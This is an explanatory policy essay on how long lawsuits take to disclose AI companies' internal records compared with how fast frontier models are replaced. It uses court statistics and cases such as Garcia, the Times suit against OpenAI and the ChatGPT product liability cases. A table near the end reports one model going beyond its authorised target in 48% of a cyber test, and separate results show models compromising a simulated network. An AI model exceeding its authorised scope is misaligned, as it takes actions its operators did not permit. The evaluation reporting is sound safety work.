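# Litigation delay and the governance of fast-changing AI models

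## What lawsuits disclose and why the delay is disputed

In the United States, a person who sues a company can usually force it to hand over internal emails, test results and memos, and can have lawyers question its staff under oath. Some of that material later becomes public. Litigation disclosure is internal company information that reaches officials or the public through a lawsuit or the legal investigation before it. It has often come years after the harm that prompted the suit. People dispute whether it can help govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because companies replace those models so quickly.

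Most of these suits are tort suits. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to a person or to property. The most common kind is negligence, for which a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. Products liability, the best-known example, generally requires proof that a product was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused the injury, though the rules vary by state and some closely resemble negligence.

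Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only tort standard that clearly applies to AI developers so far. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". This matters for disclosure because negligence depends on what a company could foresee and what it did about it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it. Within months, a bad actor uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. To win, the victims would have to show how the company tested the model and what precautions it skipped, and most of that evidence would be in the company's own files.

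### The course of a civil case

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for money or an order. The complaint and nearly all related filings are available on PACER, the federal courts' online records system, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists. The complaint rarely contains much from inside the company because the plaintiff has not yet seen its files. A family suing over a chatbot may have the chat logs by then but will not have the developer's test results. Suits by state attorneys general can be an exception because these officials can demand documents before suing.

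In federal court, a defendant generally has 21 days to answer the complaint or file a motion to dismiss. The motion can argue, for instance, that the court lacks authority over the case or that the complaint states no claim the law will enforce. Because this is a legal argument, the company can make it without disclosing its files. If the judge grants the motion in full, the case normally ends and outsiders learn nothing new. One early AI case got past this point in 2025, when a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the maker of the Character.AI chatbots over a boy's suicide.

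The judge then meets the parties and sets a schedule for discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Lawyers send written questions and take depositions, in which a court reporter transcribes a witness's testimony word for word. The parties often dispute what each must produce, and the judge has to rule on those disputes.

The plaintiff's lawyers first read the defendant's internal records during discovery, but the public does not see them then. Journalists have no right to attend depositions or see unfiled discovery material, and federal procedure keeps most of that material out of the court file. *Filing of Discovery Documents*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, explains that Rule 5(d) bars parties from filing depositions, document requests or the responses to them until they use them in the case or the judge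 orders it. A judge can also issue a protective order to keep the documents exchanged in a lawsuit confidential.

Internal documents tend to become public when a lawyer needs one to support an argument. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Filing Discovery* (2020) allows a party to file discovery material to support a motion, response or reply, or when using it at a trial or other hearing. Before trial, this is most likely to happen with a motion for summary judgment, which often follows discovery. The motion asks the judge to decide some or all of the case on the ground that no factual dispute needs a trial, and each side supports its brief with evidence.

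Court filings disclose only part of the evidence. The Tennessee court's local rule allows only excerpts that bear directly on the matter under consideration, so the public sees the pages that lawyers chose to make a point, without the rest of the file. A company can also ask the judge to seal a filing, for example to protect trade secrets. U.S. Courts says that a record of the request generally stays visible on PACER, and that media organisations sometimes oppose such requests.

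Trials make the most information public. Witnesses testify in open court, lawyers show documents to the jury, and some courts post exhibits online in cases of wide interest. But the overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement, and after a settlement both the terms and the discovery records may stay confidential. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related suits, so any internal material the companies had handed over by then may never become public.

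These are the federal rules. State courts follow much the same order under their own rules on filing and secrecy. The state rules matter more here because nine of the twelve early AI tort suits that Ramakrishnan lists as examples are in California's state courts.

### Why outsiders want the documents

Frontier developers hold most of the leading expertise, data and technology in their field. Ramakrishnan describes an enormous gap in knowledge between them and nearly everyone else with a stake, including regulators, judges, injured people and even academic specialists in machine learning. Policymakers therefore cannot easily check what companies tell them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier development, argues that because this development is opaque, it is difficult or impossible to assess whether self-reported safety claims correspond to any real reduction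 in the main risks.

Independent organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities close some of the gap, but they depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives them a strong reason not to jeopardise that access. Many of their staff used to work at the same companies, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that some still hold shares or options.

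Discovery can compel developers to hand over evidence they would not share voluntarily. An evaluator's test can show what a model does, while emails, minutes and testimony can show that managers knew about it, when they knew, and what they decided. Interpreting this material also takes expertise, and Ramakrishnan warns that even plaintiffs with plenty of evidence may struggle to find experts able and willing to explain it to a jury.

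### The objection from delay

The strongest argument against relying on litigation disclosure is that the documents, though valuable, come out too late.

1. Litigation disclosure takes years. The disclosure lag, meaning the time from a harm to the disclosure of what the company knew about it, has to cover the filing of a suit, the motion to dismiss, discovery, and then some event that brings the documents into the open.
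2. Companies replace frontier models in months. By the time documents about a model become public, the company is several model generations further on, a model generation being a company's leading model from its release until a stronger one replaces it.
3. Decisions about frontier AI need facts about current models, and documents about a superseded model do not supply them.
4. Litigation disclosure can improve those decisions only through the facts it brings out.

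Conclusion: litigation disclosures come too late to help govern frontier AI.

Critics seldom state premise 4, but the argument needs it. Without it, a lawsuit might still do some good in a way that doesn't depend on anyone reading the documents.

Van der Merwe and colleagues, who were broadly sympathetic to tort law, gave an early statement of premise 1. They warned that "several years or even decades" often separate the filing of a tort claim from a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before judgment. They were concerned that tort rules might change too slowly to give AI developers sensible incentives, because courts develop those rules only as cases reach them. Their estimate applies only loosely to the objection about documents. Documents can surface at summary judgment, well before a final judgment, so the wait can be shorter than their range suggests. But they count from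 filing, and a victim may not sue until long after the harm.

Several observations support premise 2. Ramakrishnan observes that the most powerful systems are far more capable than those of a couple of years earlier. Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center and other think tanks, pointed out in 2025 that developers also revise models between releases, changing their weights (the numerical settings that determine a model's behaviour) almost weekly. Many of those revisions are small fixes, so they are weaker evidence for the premise than the release of a new leading model.

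Ramakrishnan's change of mind shows why critics press premise 3. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that government should build on tort law, and that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article he withdraws that view, arguing that such capabilities are now emerging. One of his examples is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that one of its newest models had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An official could learn very little about that risk from test results for a 2023 model. The facts behind his judgment changed in less than two years, which is a short time for a contested lawsuit.

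He now holds that it will become "increasingly untenable" to treat after-the-fact mechanisms such as liability as the main strategy. He wants ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before any harm occurs, which would require developers to investigate and mitigate their risks and let independent parties check that they do. Slow courts are a small part of his reasoning. He is more concerned that fear of liability discourages companies from looking for risks, and that some harms would be too large for any developer to pay for. Still, his position includes a timing objection that faster courts would not answer, because a tort suit cannot begin until somebody has been injured.

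### Ball's argument about speed

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that tort law has a useful role where people and businesses use AI, but argues against relying on it to govern frontier development, partly for reasons of speed.

Very few tort cases reach trial, he notes, because courts dismiss the rest or the parties settle them. Almost none of the harms that tort law is supposed to address therefore lead to findings of fact or a precedent. This is a harder problem for disclosure than delay is, because waiting longer does not help if a case ends before documents become public.

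Ball's other point about time is that "every month matters" in AI development, given the competition with China. He argues that one bad ruling could push the American industry off its current path for far longer than a month. This differs from the objection from delay, though people sometimes cite it as part of that objection, which is that courts are too slow to keep up with the companies. Ball fears that courts will slow the companies down, so a quicker court would not reassure him if it ruled badly. He also did not think developers could count on courts being slow. Two months earlier, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he told them that tort liability in all likelihood already applied to their systems, and that courts "move slowly" but "do move".

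### The replies

People who think litigation disclosure is still worth having make three replies, and each attacks a different premise.

One reply is that much of what lawsuits disclose is company-level information, meaning facts about how a company decides, tests, staffs, monitors and reports regardless of the model, and that these facts stay true for longer than a model stays current. This challenges premise 3, or at least its second half, since an old document might describe habits the company still has. Ball supplies some of the reasoning, although he was arguing about regulation, not lawsuits. Because models change so fast, he proposes that rules should apply to the corporate entity, including its research practices and internal processes, because that concept is less likely to go out of date. This reply depends mostly on the distinction between company-level information and model-specific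 information, which covers what one model could do, how it behaved or how its developer tested it.

Another objection to premise 1 is that some AI cases, and some legal routes other than an ordinary tort suit, bring documents out much sooner than the familiar examples of slow litigation suggest.

The remaining reply, which contradicts premise 4, is that companies that expect a lawsuit change what they do before any document appears. After warning about delays of years and decades, Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest in a parenthesis that companies want to avoid long, expensive cases, so slow courts can add to the pressure to behave safely.

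## How to measure the delay from harm to disclosure

To say that a disclosure came too late, one needs a start date and an end date. Court statistics and most news reports count from the filing of the lawsuit, because that date is public and exact. The disclosure lag starts earlier, at the harm, and ends on the day officials or the public can read what the company knew. It is the sum of four waits:

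L = H + M + D + U

- **H (harm to filing)** runs from the injury to the complaint.
- **M (filing to the ruling on dismissal)** runs from the complaint to the judge's decision on the motion to dismiss.
- **D (discovery)** runs from that decision to the day the company hands the document in question to the other side.
- **U (the wait for publication)** runs from the handover to the day the document becomes public, either in an unsealed filing or at trial.

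The stages can overlap. Some judges let discovery start before they rule on dismissal, and a document handed over before the ruling makes D negative. The four parts still add up to the time from harm to publication.

A document's age at disclosure can differ from the lag. If a company wrote a memo before the harm, the memo's age is the lag plus the time between the memo and the harm. Suppose a developer tests a model in January, someone is hurt in June, and the test report becomes public three years after the injury. The lag is 36 months and the report is 41 months old. The age of a memo written after the harm is less than the lag. Document age is a better guide than the lag to how outdated the facts are, since the lag measures how long the legal process took to reach them.

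### What lengthens each part

H is short when the victim immediately notices the injury and its cause. It is longer when an illness develops slowly or nobody connects it with the product. Deadlines for suing limit H, and California gives most injured people two years. But the two years may not start until the person has reason to suspect the cause, and they generally pause while the person is a minor. Many people suing over chatbots and social media were minors when they were hurt, so H can be many years in those cases.

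M depends on the judge's workload and on how often the parties change their arguments. The parties routinely agree to extend the 21-day deadline for a response, and plaintiffs amend their complaints. If many people file similar suits, a panel of judges may send them all to one court, where the new judge has to organise them before ruling on anything. Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motion to dismiss in *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI in April 2025, 15 months after the newspaper filed it.

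D grows with the volume of records and the number of disputes about them. Companies object that a request is too broad, too costly or too intrusive for their users. They also claim privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* describes a hearing of nearly three hours on whether OpenAI had to share one set of messages with the authors and newspapers suing it.

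U depends mostly on secrecy rules. Judges usually sign a protective order early in a case, often drafted by the parties together. The company then marks documents as confidential on its own judgement, and the other side has to challenge a label to get it removed. The federal court for Northern California, home to several of the leading AI developers, publishes a model order that parties can adopt. It requires each side to return or destroy the other's protected material within 60 days of the end of the case.

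A document is harder to keep confidential once a lawyer attaches it to a motion. Federal courts in California generally require "compelling reasons" to seal evidence in a motion that could decide the case, a stricter test than the "good cause" required for material the parties only exchange with each other. The judge may have to review sealing requests one document at a time. The public often gets a redacted version first and a fuller one months later, so a single document can have two publication dates.

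A settlement stops the disclosure process, so if a case settles before any internal information comes out, the lag has no end date. A researcher who drops such cases and averages the rest will make litigation look faster and more revealing than it is. To avoid this, researchers can report both the share of cases that disclosed any internal information and the median lag among those that did.

### What the federal figures cover

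No official body publishes the disclosure lag. The nearest official figures are on how long federal civil cases last, which U.S. Courts updates every quarter. Its *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (Table C-5) lists 355,243 cases that ended in the year to September 2025. Of these, 1,462, or about one in 240, ended at or during trial, and half of those took more than 30.7 months.

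Table C-5 measures the time from filing to the end of the case. U.S. Courts' *Time Intervals from Filing Date to Beginning Date for Completed Civil Trials* (Table T-3) measures the time from filing to the start of the trial, which suits disclosure better because lawyers show exhibits during the trial. The national median in T-3 is 34.8 months, longer than in C-5 even though T-3 measures to an earlier point in the case. The two tables count different cases, and T-3 leaves out trials held by magistrate judges, the junior judges who handle some civil cases.

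U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* gives newer national figures, for the year to June 2026. U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* and the companion tables for the other circuits give the same figures for each district. Northern California and Southern New York matter most here because they host the social media cases and the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, respectively.

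| Median months | All districts | Northern California | Southern New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing to end of case, if it ended at or during trial (C-5, year to September 2025) | 30.7 | 36.9 | 51.7 |
| Filing to start of trial (T-3, year to September 2025) | 34.8 | 38.9 | 34.5 |
| Filing to start of trial, juries only (T-3, year to September 2025) | 37.0 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| Filing to start of trial (year to June 2026) | 33.7 | 29.9 | 38.4 |
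| Filing to end of case, all civil cases (year to June 2026) | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

The district medians are based on few cases. Northern California's median of 38.9 months comes from 38 trials, so the drop to 29.9 in the later period may be weak evidence that the court became faster. If a suit filed there in December 2026 reached trial, the trial would start in mid-2029 at the faster pace or early 2030 at the slower one. Both dates are forecasts for an unusual case, since few suits reach trial.

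Mass litigation makes the overall median almost useless for this purpose. In the year to September 2025, the median for all civil cases was 15.6 months, but more than four in ten of those cases (148,428) came from the Northern District of Florida, where the median was 47.7 months. That court had managed the mass litigation over 3M's military earplugs, which 3M agreed to settle in 2023. In ten of the twelve federal circuits, the median was between 5.7 and 9.4 months. The national median fell from 22.5 months in the year to June 2025 to 6.9 months in the year to June 2026, while the median time to trial barely changed, from 34.1 to 33.7 months.

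All these figures also leave out H, because they count from the day a case is filed, as U.S. Courts' *Explanation of Selected Terms* confirms. They cover only cases that ended or reached trial in a given year, so they don't measure how long pending cases will take. In June 2026, 125,478 civil cases, 26.2% of those pending, were more than three years old. The figures also exclude state courts, where most of the early AI injury suits are, including the ChatGPT product liability cases.

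The length of a case, even if known exactly, does not measure the delay from harm to disclosure. A complaint can quote internal documents on the first day if the plaintiff already has them, and an unsealed motion can release hundreds of pages a year or more before trial. A protective order followed by a settlement can keep the same pages private permanently. The relevant docket dates are therefore those of the first public filings that quote the company's own records.

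### The social media addiction cases

In October 2022 a federal panel combined lawsuits by families who said that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube had harmed young people's mental health. It sent them to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Northern California, and school districts and state governments later joined. In a coordinated proceeding like this, one judge manages many similar lawsuits and usually tries a few first. A Los Angeles judge ran a parallel proceeding for suits in California's state courts. In November 2023, 13 months after the panel combined the cases, Gonzalez Rogers let many of the federal claims go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Mass Tort Cases to Highlight 2026 Trial Schedule* (2025) listed test trials in state and federal court for 2026, and the first opened in Los Angeles that February.

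Important Meta documents became public at three times and by three routes. The quickest route was a leak. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published material from Frances Haugen, a former employee. It included a 2019 slide on which researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The slide was about two years old, and the leak came a year before the cases were combined.

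The next batch came from a complaint that dozens of states filed against Meta in October 2023, using records they had already demanded through investigative subpoenas. Much of it was blacked out at first, but a fuller version released about a month later alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. Some of the underlying facts were by then more than four years old and others only months old. The public learned of them over two years before the first trial.

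Discovery produced the oldest of the three. In November 2025 the plaintiffs filed a brief opposing summary judgment that described a 2020 Meta study, code-named Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs said Meta had buried the result. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. The study was five years old when the brief was filed, and 37 months had passed since the panel combined the cases. At first the public could read only the plaintiffs' description of the study, because Meta was contesting the release of the exhibits.

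The lag is longer still when counted from the harm. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial, known by the initials K.G.M., was 20 when it opened and said she had started using Instagram at nine, in about 2015. She sued in 2023. On those dates, H was about eight years, and the November 2025 brief appeared about ten years after the harm began. The study was about five years old by then, because Meta ran it when she was already a user. The federal median for time to trial covers less than half of her wait.

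The size of the proceeding also made it harder for settlements to prevent disclosure. Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. shortly before the trial, but Meta and YouTube did not, and Mark Zuckerberg testified in open court. Even if all four had settled with her, other plaintiffs would still have had the same documents and their own upcoming trials.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia* moved faster at every stage but has so far produced far less disclosure. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, so H was about eight months. The judge declined to dismiss most of the case in May 2025, so M was seven months. She also allowed claims against Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. In January 2026, 22 months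 after the death, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

The judge had set a trial for November 2026, 25 months after filing, slightly less than the median of 28.6 months for the Middle District of Florida in the year to June 2026. Had the trial opened on time, the delay from harm to disclosure would have been at most about 33 months, and shorter if summary judgment had made documents public first. The case settled before either happened.

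The public learned a good deal from the complaint, which quoted the boy's conversations with the chatbot, but his family already had those. A trial might have shown how Character.AI tested its chatbots' responses to children who wrote about suicide, whether staff had seen similar conversations before February 2024, and what Google's engineers thought of the risks. The case produced no public findings on any of these. The settlement does not destroy the evidence, and a state attorney general could still demand it. But the four related suits also settled, which removed the other plaintiffs who might have made the documents public.

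*Garcia* is therefore a poor example for either side of the argument about delay. It shows that an AI case need not take years to get past a motion to dismiss. But it should not count as a disclosure after 22 months, because the settlement reached then ended the prospect of disclosure through that lawsuit.

### The news publishers and OpenAI

The news publishers' copyright case shows how long D can be when the two sides disagree about what a company can search. *The New York Times* sued in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's debut, and other publishers followed. They wanted evidence that a plaintiff in a safety case might also want, including training data and records of users' conversations.

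The publishers' motion for sanctions, filed in July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026), gives the fullest chronology, though it is one side's account and many passages are blacked out. The *Times* made its first discovery requests in February 2024, more than a year before the ruling on dismissal, so discovery and M overlapped. In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyer told the court that the company did "not currently have tools to search" its training data efficiently. The court then had OpenAI set up a secure room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data themselves.

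The two sides then fought over ChatGPT conversations. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted 20 million as a first step. In a sworn statement in May 2025, OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco said the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of these conversations for specific content. OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million, and the court ordered it to. The conversations arrived in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called the data unusable. OpenAI provided a version with fewer redactions in late January 2026, when the conversations the publishers had originally asked for were between 14 months and more than three years old.

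Wang found that Monaco had been unprepared for his first deposition and ordered a second. It took place in April 2026, six weeks after the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say it showed that OpenAI had been able to run such searches all along and had already run some, including through an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They also say that OpenAI had a separate set of 78 million conversations with identifying details already removed. They count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings that they would not otherwise have needed, and they want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million.

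*News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman who called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the publishers were trying to invade users' privacy. OpenAI argued in its formal reply in August that the publishers had mischaracterised routine practice in a heavily contested case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The privacy objection has some force, whatever the merits of the rest, because the conversations belong to people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI also disputes an earlier accusation that it erased the publishers' search results. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that a change the *Times* had requested wiped a folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data was lost.

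If the publishers are right, OpenAI's statements account for up to 19 months of delay, from the September 2024 hearing to the second deposition. About seven of those months came before the ruling on dismissal and count toward M, and the other 12 count toward D. The true figures would be lower, because the parties were also fighting over other things in those months. If OpenAI is right, the delay came from privacy, cost and the difficulty of handling billions of records. Either explanation could apply to a safety case that needed the same kind of evidence. An estimate of D for an AI developer should therefore allow for a long dispute about what the company can search, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

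The public has learned less than the publishers' lawyers have. The publishers' motion appeared 30 months after the first complaint and about 43 months after ChatGPT's release. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) notes that most of Monaco's testimony is blacked out in the public court papers. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang had ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs parts of its president's journal, along with 88 million records of ChatGPT output from before the company added a filter against reproducing protected text. Such an order ends D for those documents, but U continues until a lawyer uses them in public. The next opportunity to do so is summary judgment. Under Stein's schedule for the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's output, the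 last brief would be due on December 18, 2026, almost three years after the *Times* sued, according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

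## How to measure how much AI models change during the delay

A 33-month delay makes a document far less useful if the company replaces its leading model every few months than if it keeps one for years. To put a number on this, divide the delay by the average time between one company's leading releases:

G = L / I

- **G** is the number of model generations that pass.
- **L** is the disclosure lag in months. To find how outdated a single document is, use its document age instead.
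- **I** is the average interval between releases: the time from the first release to the last in a chosen period, divided by the number of releases after the first.

### Counting generations at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *Changelog* give most of its release dates, and the dates in its model names fill some gaps. The date for GPT-5.2 comes from Devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's notes. The last release date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest leading model. OpenAI also lists when it shuts off models in its API, the interface developers use to build the models into their own software.

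Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates but not release dates. The earliest retirement date it gives for each current model appears to be one year after release, so subtracting a year should give the release dates from Claude Opus 4.6 onward.

| OpenAI's leading model | Released | API shutdown | Anthropic's leading model | Released | API retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 |
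| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | Apr 1, 2027 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Jan 22, 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | Not announced | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | Not before Feb 5, 2027 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | Not announced | Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | Not before Apr 16, 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Not announced | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | Not before May 28, 2027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 9, 2026 | Not announced | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | Not before Jun 9, 2027 |
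| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | Not announced | Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | Not before Sep 1, 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17, 2026 | Not announced | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | Not before Nov 9, 2027 |

OpenAI released seven leading models in the 467 days after GPT-5, or one every 67 days. Anthropic released seven in the 461 days after Claude Opus 4.1, or one every 66 days. The interval between models, *I*, is therefore about 2.2 months for either company. At this pace, 15 generations would have passed in the roughly 33 months that *Garcia* was due to take from harm to trial.

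The result depends heavily on what counts as a new generation. The table includes every model that became its company's best general-purpose model, even briefly, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for 12 days. The table leaves out cheaper models and specialised ones, such as GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released as a coding model and a fast chat model. Adding GPT-5.3 would cut OpenAI's interval to 1.9 months.

A stricter rule counts only new families of models. OpenAI took two steps in 28 months, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5 and then GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic took two steps in 27 months, from Claude Opus 3 in early 2024 to Claude Opus 4 and then Claude Fable 5. The interval I is then about 14 months, so the 33-month lag covers only 2.4 generations.

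So the same document can be 15 generations old or just over two, depending on how generations are counted. The higher count matches the definition of a model generation used here, but an official who hears only one figure should ask for the other.

An average also hides changes of pace. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI released o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3, so a new leading model arrived about every four months. Dividing the 30 months from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra by the 2.2-month average gives 14 generations, but the true number is 11. Counting the releases in the list is better when the lag is already over. Division is useful for forecasts, although a forecast to 2029 assumes that companies will keep up a pace they reached only in 2025.

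### Abrupt changes between generations

Counting model generations treats each one as an equal advance, which was badly wrong for cybersecurity in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

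OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that in September 2026 an official had read an internal report that correctly described GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on a network like this one. The report would have been at most a few months old, and few lawsuits could produce a document that recent. But it would have been one generation behind, so an official who relied on it would have been wrong about OpenAI's best model.

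The test results do not show what members of the public can do with the models, because AISI switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes this limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

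Other measures changed by very different amounts between the same two models. OpenAI's figures come from its launch material for GPT-6 Astra, including *GPT-6 Astra*, so the company had an interest in showing improvement.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised the Zero Energy network | Never | Every completed run | AISI |
| Success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% | Irregular |
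| Success at simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% | Irregular |
| Success at evasion | 51% | 52% | Irregular |
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Refused disallowed cyber requests | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI |

An old document about evasion would still have been accurate, but one about staying within an authorised target would have made the new model look worse than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol ran that second test without the safeguards it has in public use. How well a finding holds up therefore depends partly on whether it shows that a model could or could not do something. If an old model could do something dangerous, its successors probably can too, because companies rarely release a leading model that is less capable than the last. Evidence that the old model could not do it is only weak evidence about the new one. Behaviour, such as how often a model refuses a request or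 exceeds its instructions, can change in either direction.

OpenAI's risk ratings also changed. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cyber risk, but before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out the "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An official who relied on the older model's disclosed rating would have had the wrong category for the new one.

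Progress per month may also be speeding up, which a count of releases would miss. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On that measure, a one-year-old document is now about as outdated as a two-year-old one used to be. The estimate covers only one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

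METR also studied pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, it used figures OpenAI had published to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A lower loss does not translate directly into any particular ability, so this is weaker evidence about how fast a specific risk is changing.

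### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

The coordinated proceeding over GPT-4o in San Francisco is the strongest current example for critics of litigation disclosure. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of these suits, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who killed himself in April 2025. H, the wait from harm to filing, was only about four months, but OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT 19 days before they sued.

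| Date | Event | OpenAI's leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 26, 2025 | The Raines sue | GPT-5 |
| Nov 6, 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs or families sue | GPT-5 |
| Feb 3, 2026 | A judge coordinates twelve cases and pauses them | GPT-5.2 |
| Feb 13, 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 |
| Aug 4, 2026 | MLex reports the approval of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Dec 1, 2026 | The proceeding includes 33 lawsuits | GPT-6.2 Astra |

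OpenAI released five leading models between the filing of *Raine* and the approval of lead counsel, and two more by December 2026. If only model families are counted, the company moved once, from GPT-5 to GPT-6. By the time OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 was the current model there. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down the versions of GPT-4o still available to developers. It recommends GPT-6 Luna, a small model, as the replacement.

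The legal process has been slow even though the families sued quickly. In November 2025, lawyers for seven of the eight plaintiffs asked the court to coordinate the cases and said that discovery had not begun in any of them. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's ruling, *Order Re* (2026), paused every case until a new judge took over and barred the parties from filing discovery motions in the meantime.

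Six months later, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). More families have joined since (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

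Coordination may have delayed the Raines' case, since it was the oldest, but it should also spare both sides from repeating work. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the original eight cases to require depositions of at least 20 company employees and the retrieval of terabytes of records.

In the social media cases, the first brief to describe Meta's Project Mercury study appeared 37 months after the federal panel combined the suits. If the San Francisco litigation moves at the same pace, OpenAI's internal records would appear around March 2029, when records of the tests before GPT-4o's launch would be almost five years old. At the recent rate of releases, that is about 26 model generations, or four if only new families count. This forecast is rough because it relies on one earlier proceeding, which involved several companies and far more plaintiffs.

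Even the phrase "documents about GPT-4o" needs care. The plaintiffs' lawyers, when they asked for coordination, argued that all eight cases concerned the same version of the same product, with harms in or after April 2025. They had reason to stress this because the court wanted to know what the cases had in common. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, describes their petition as a partisan presentation.

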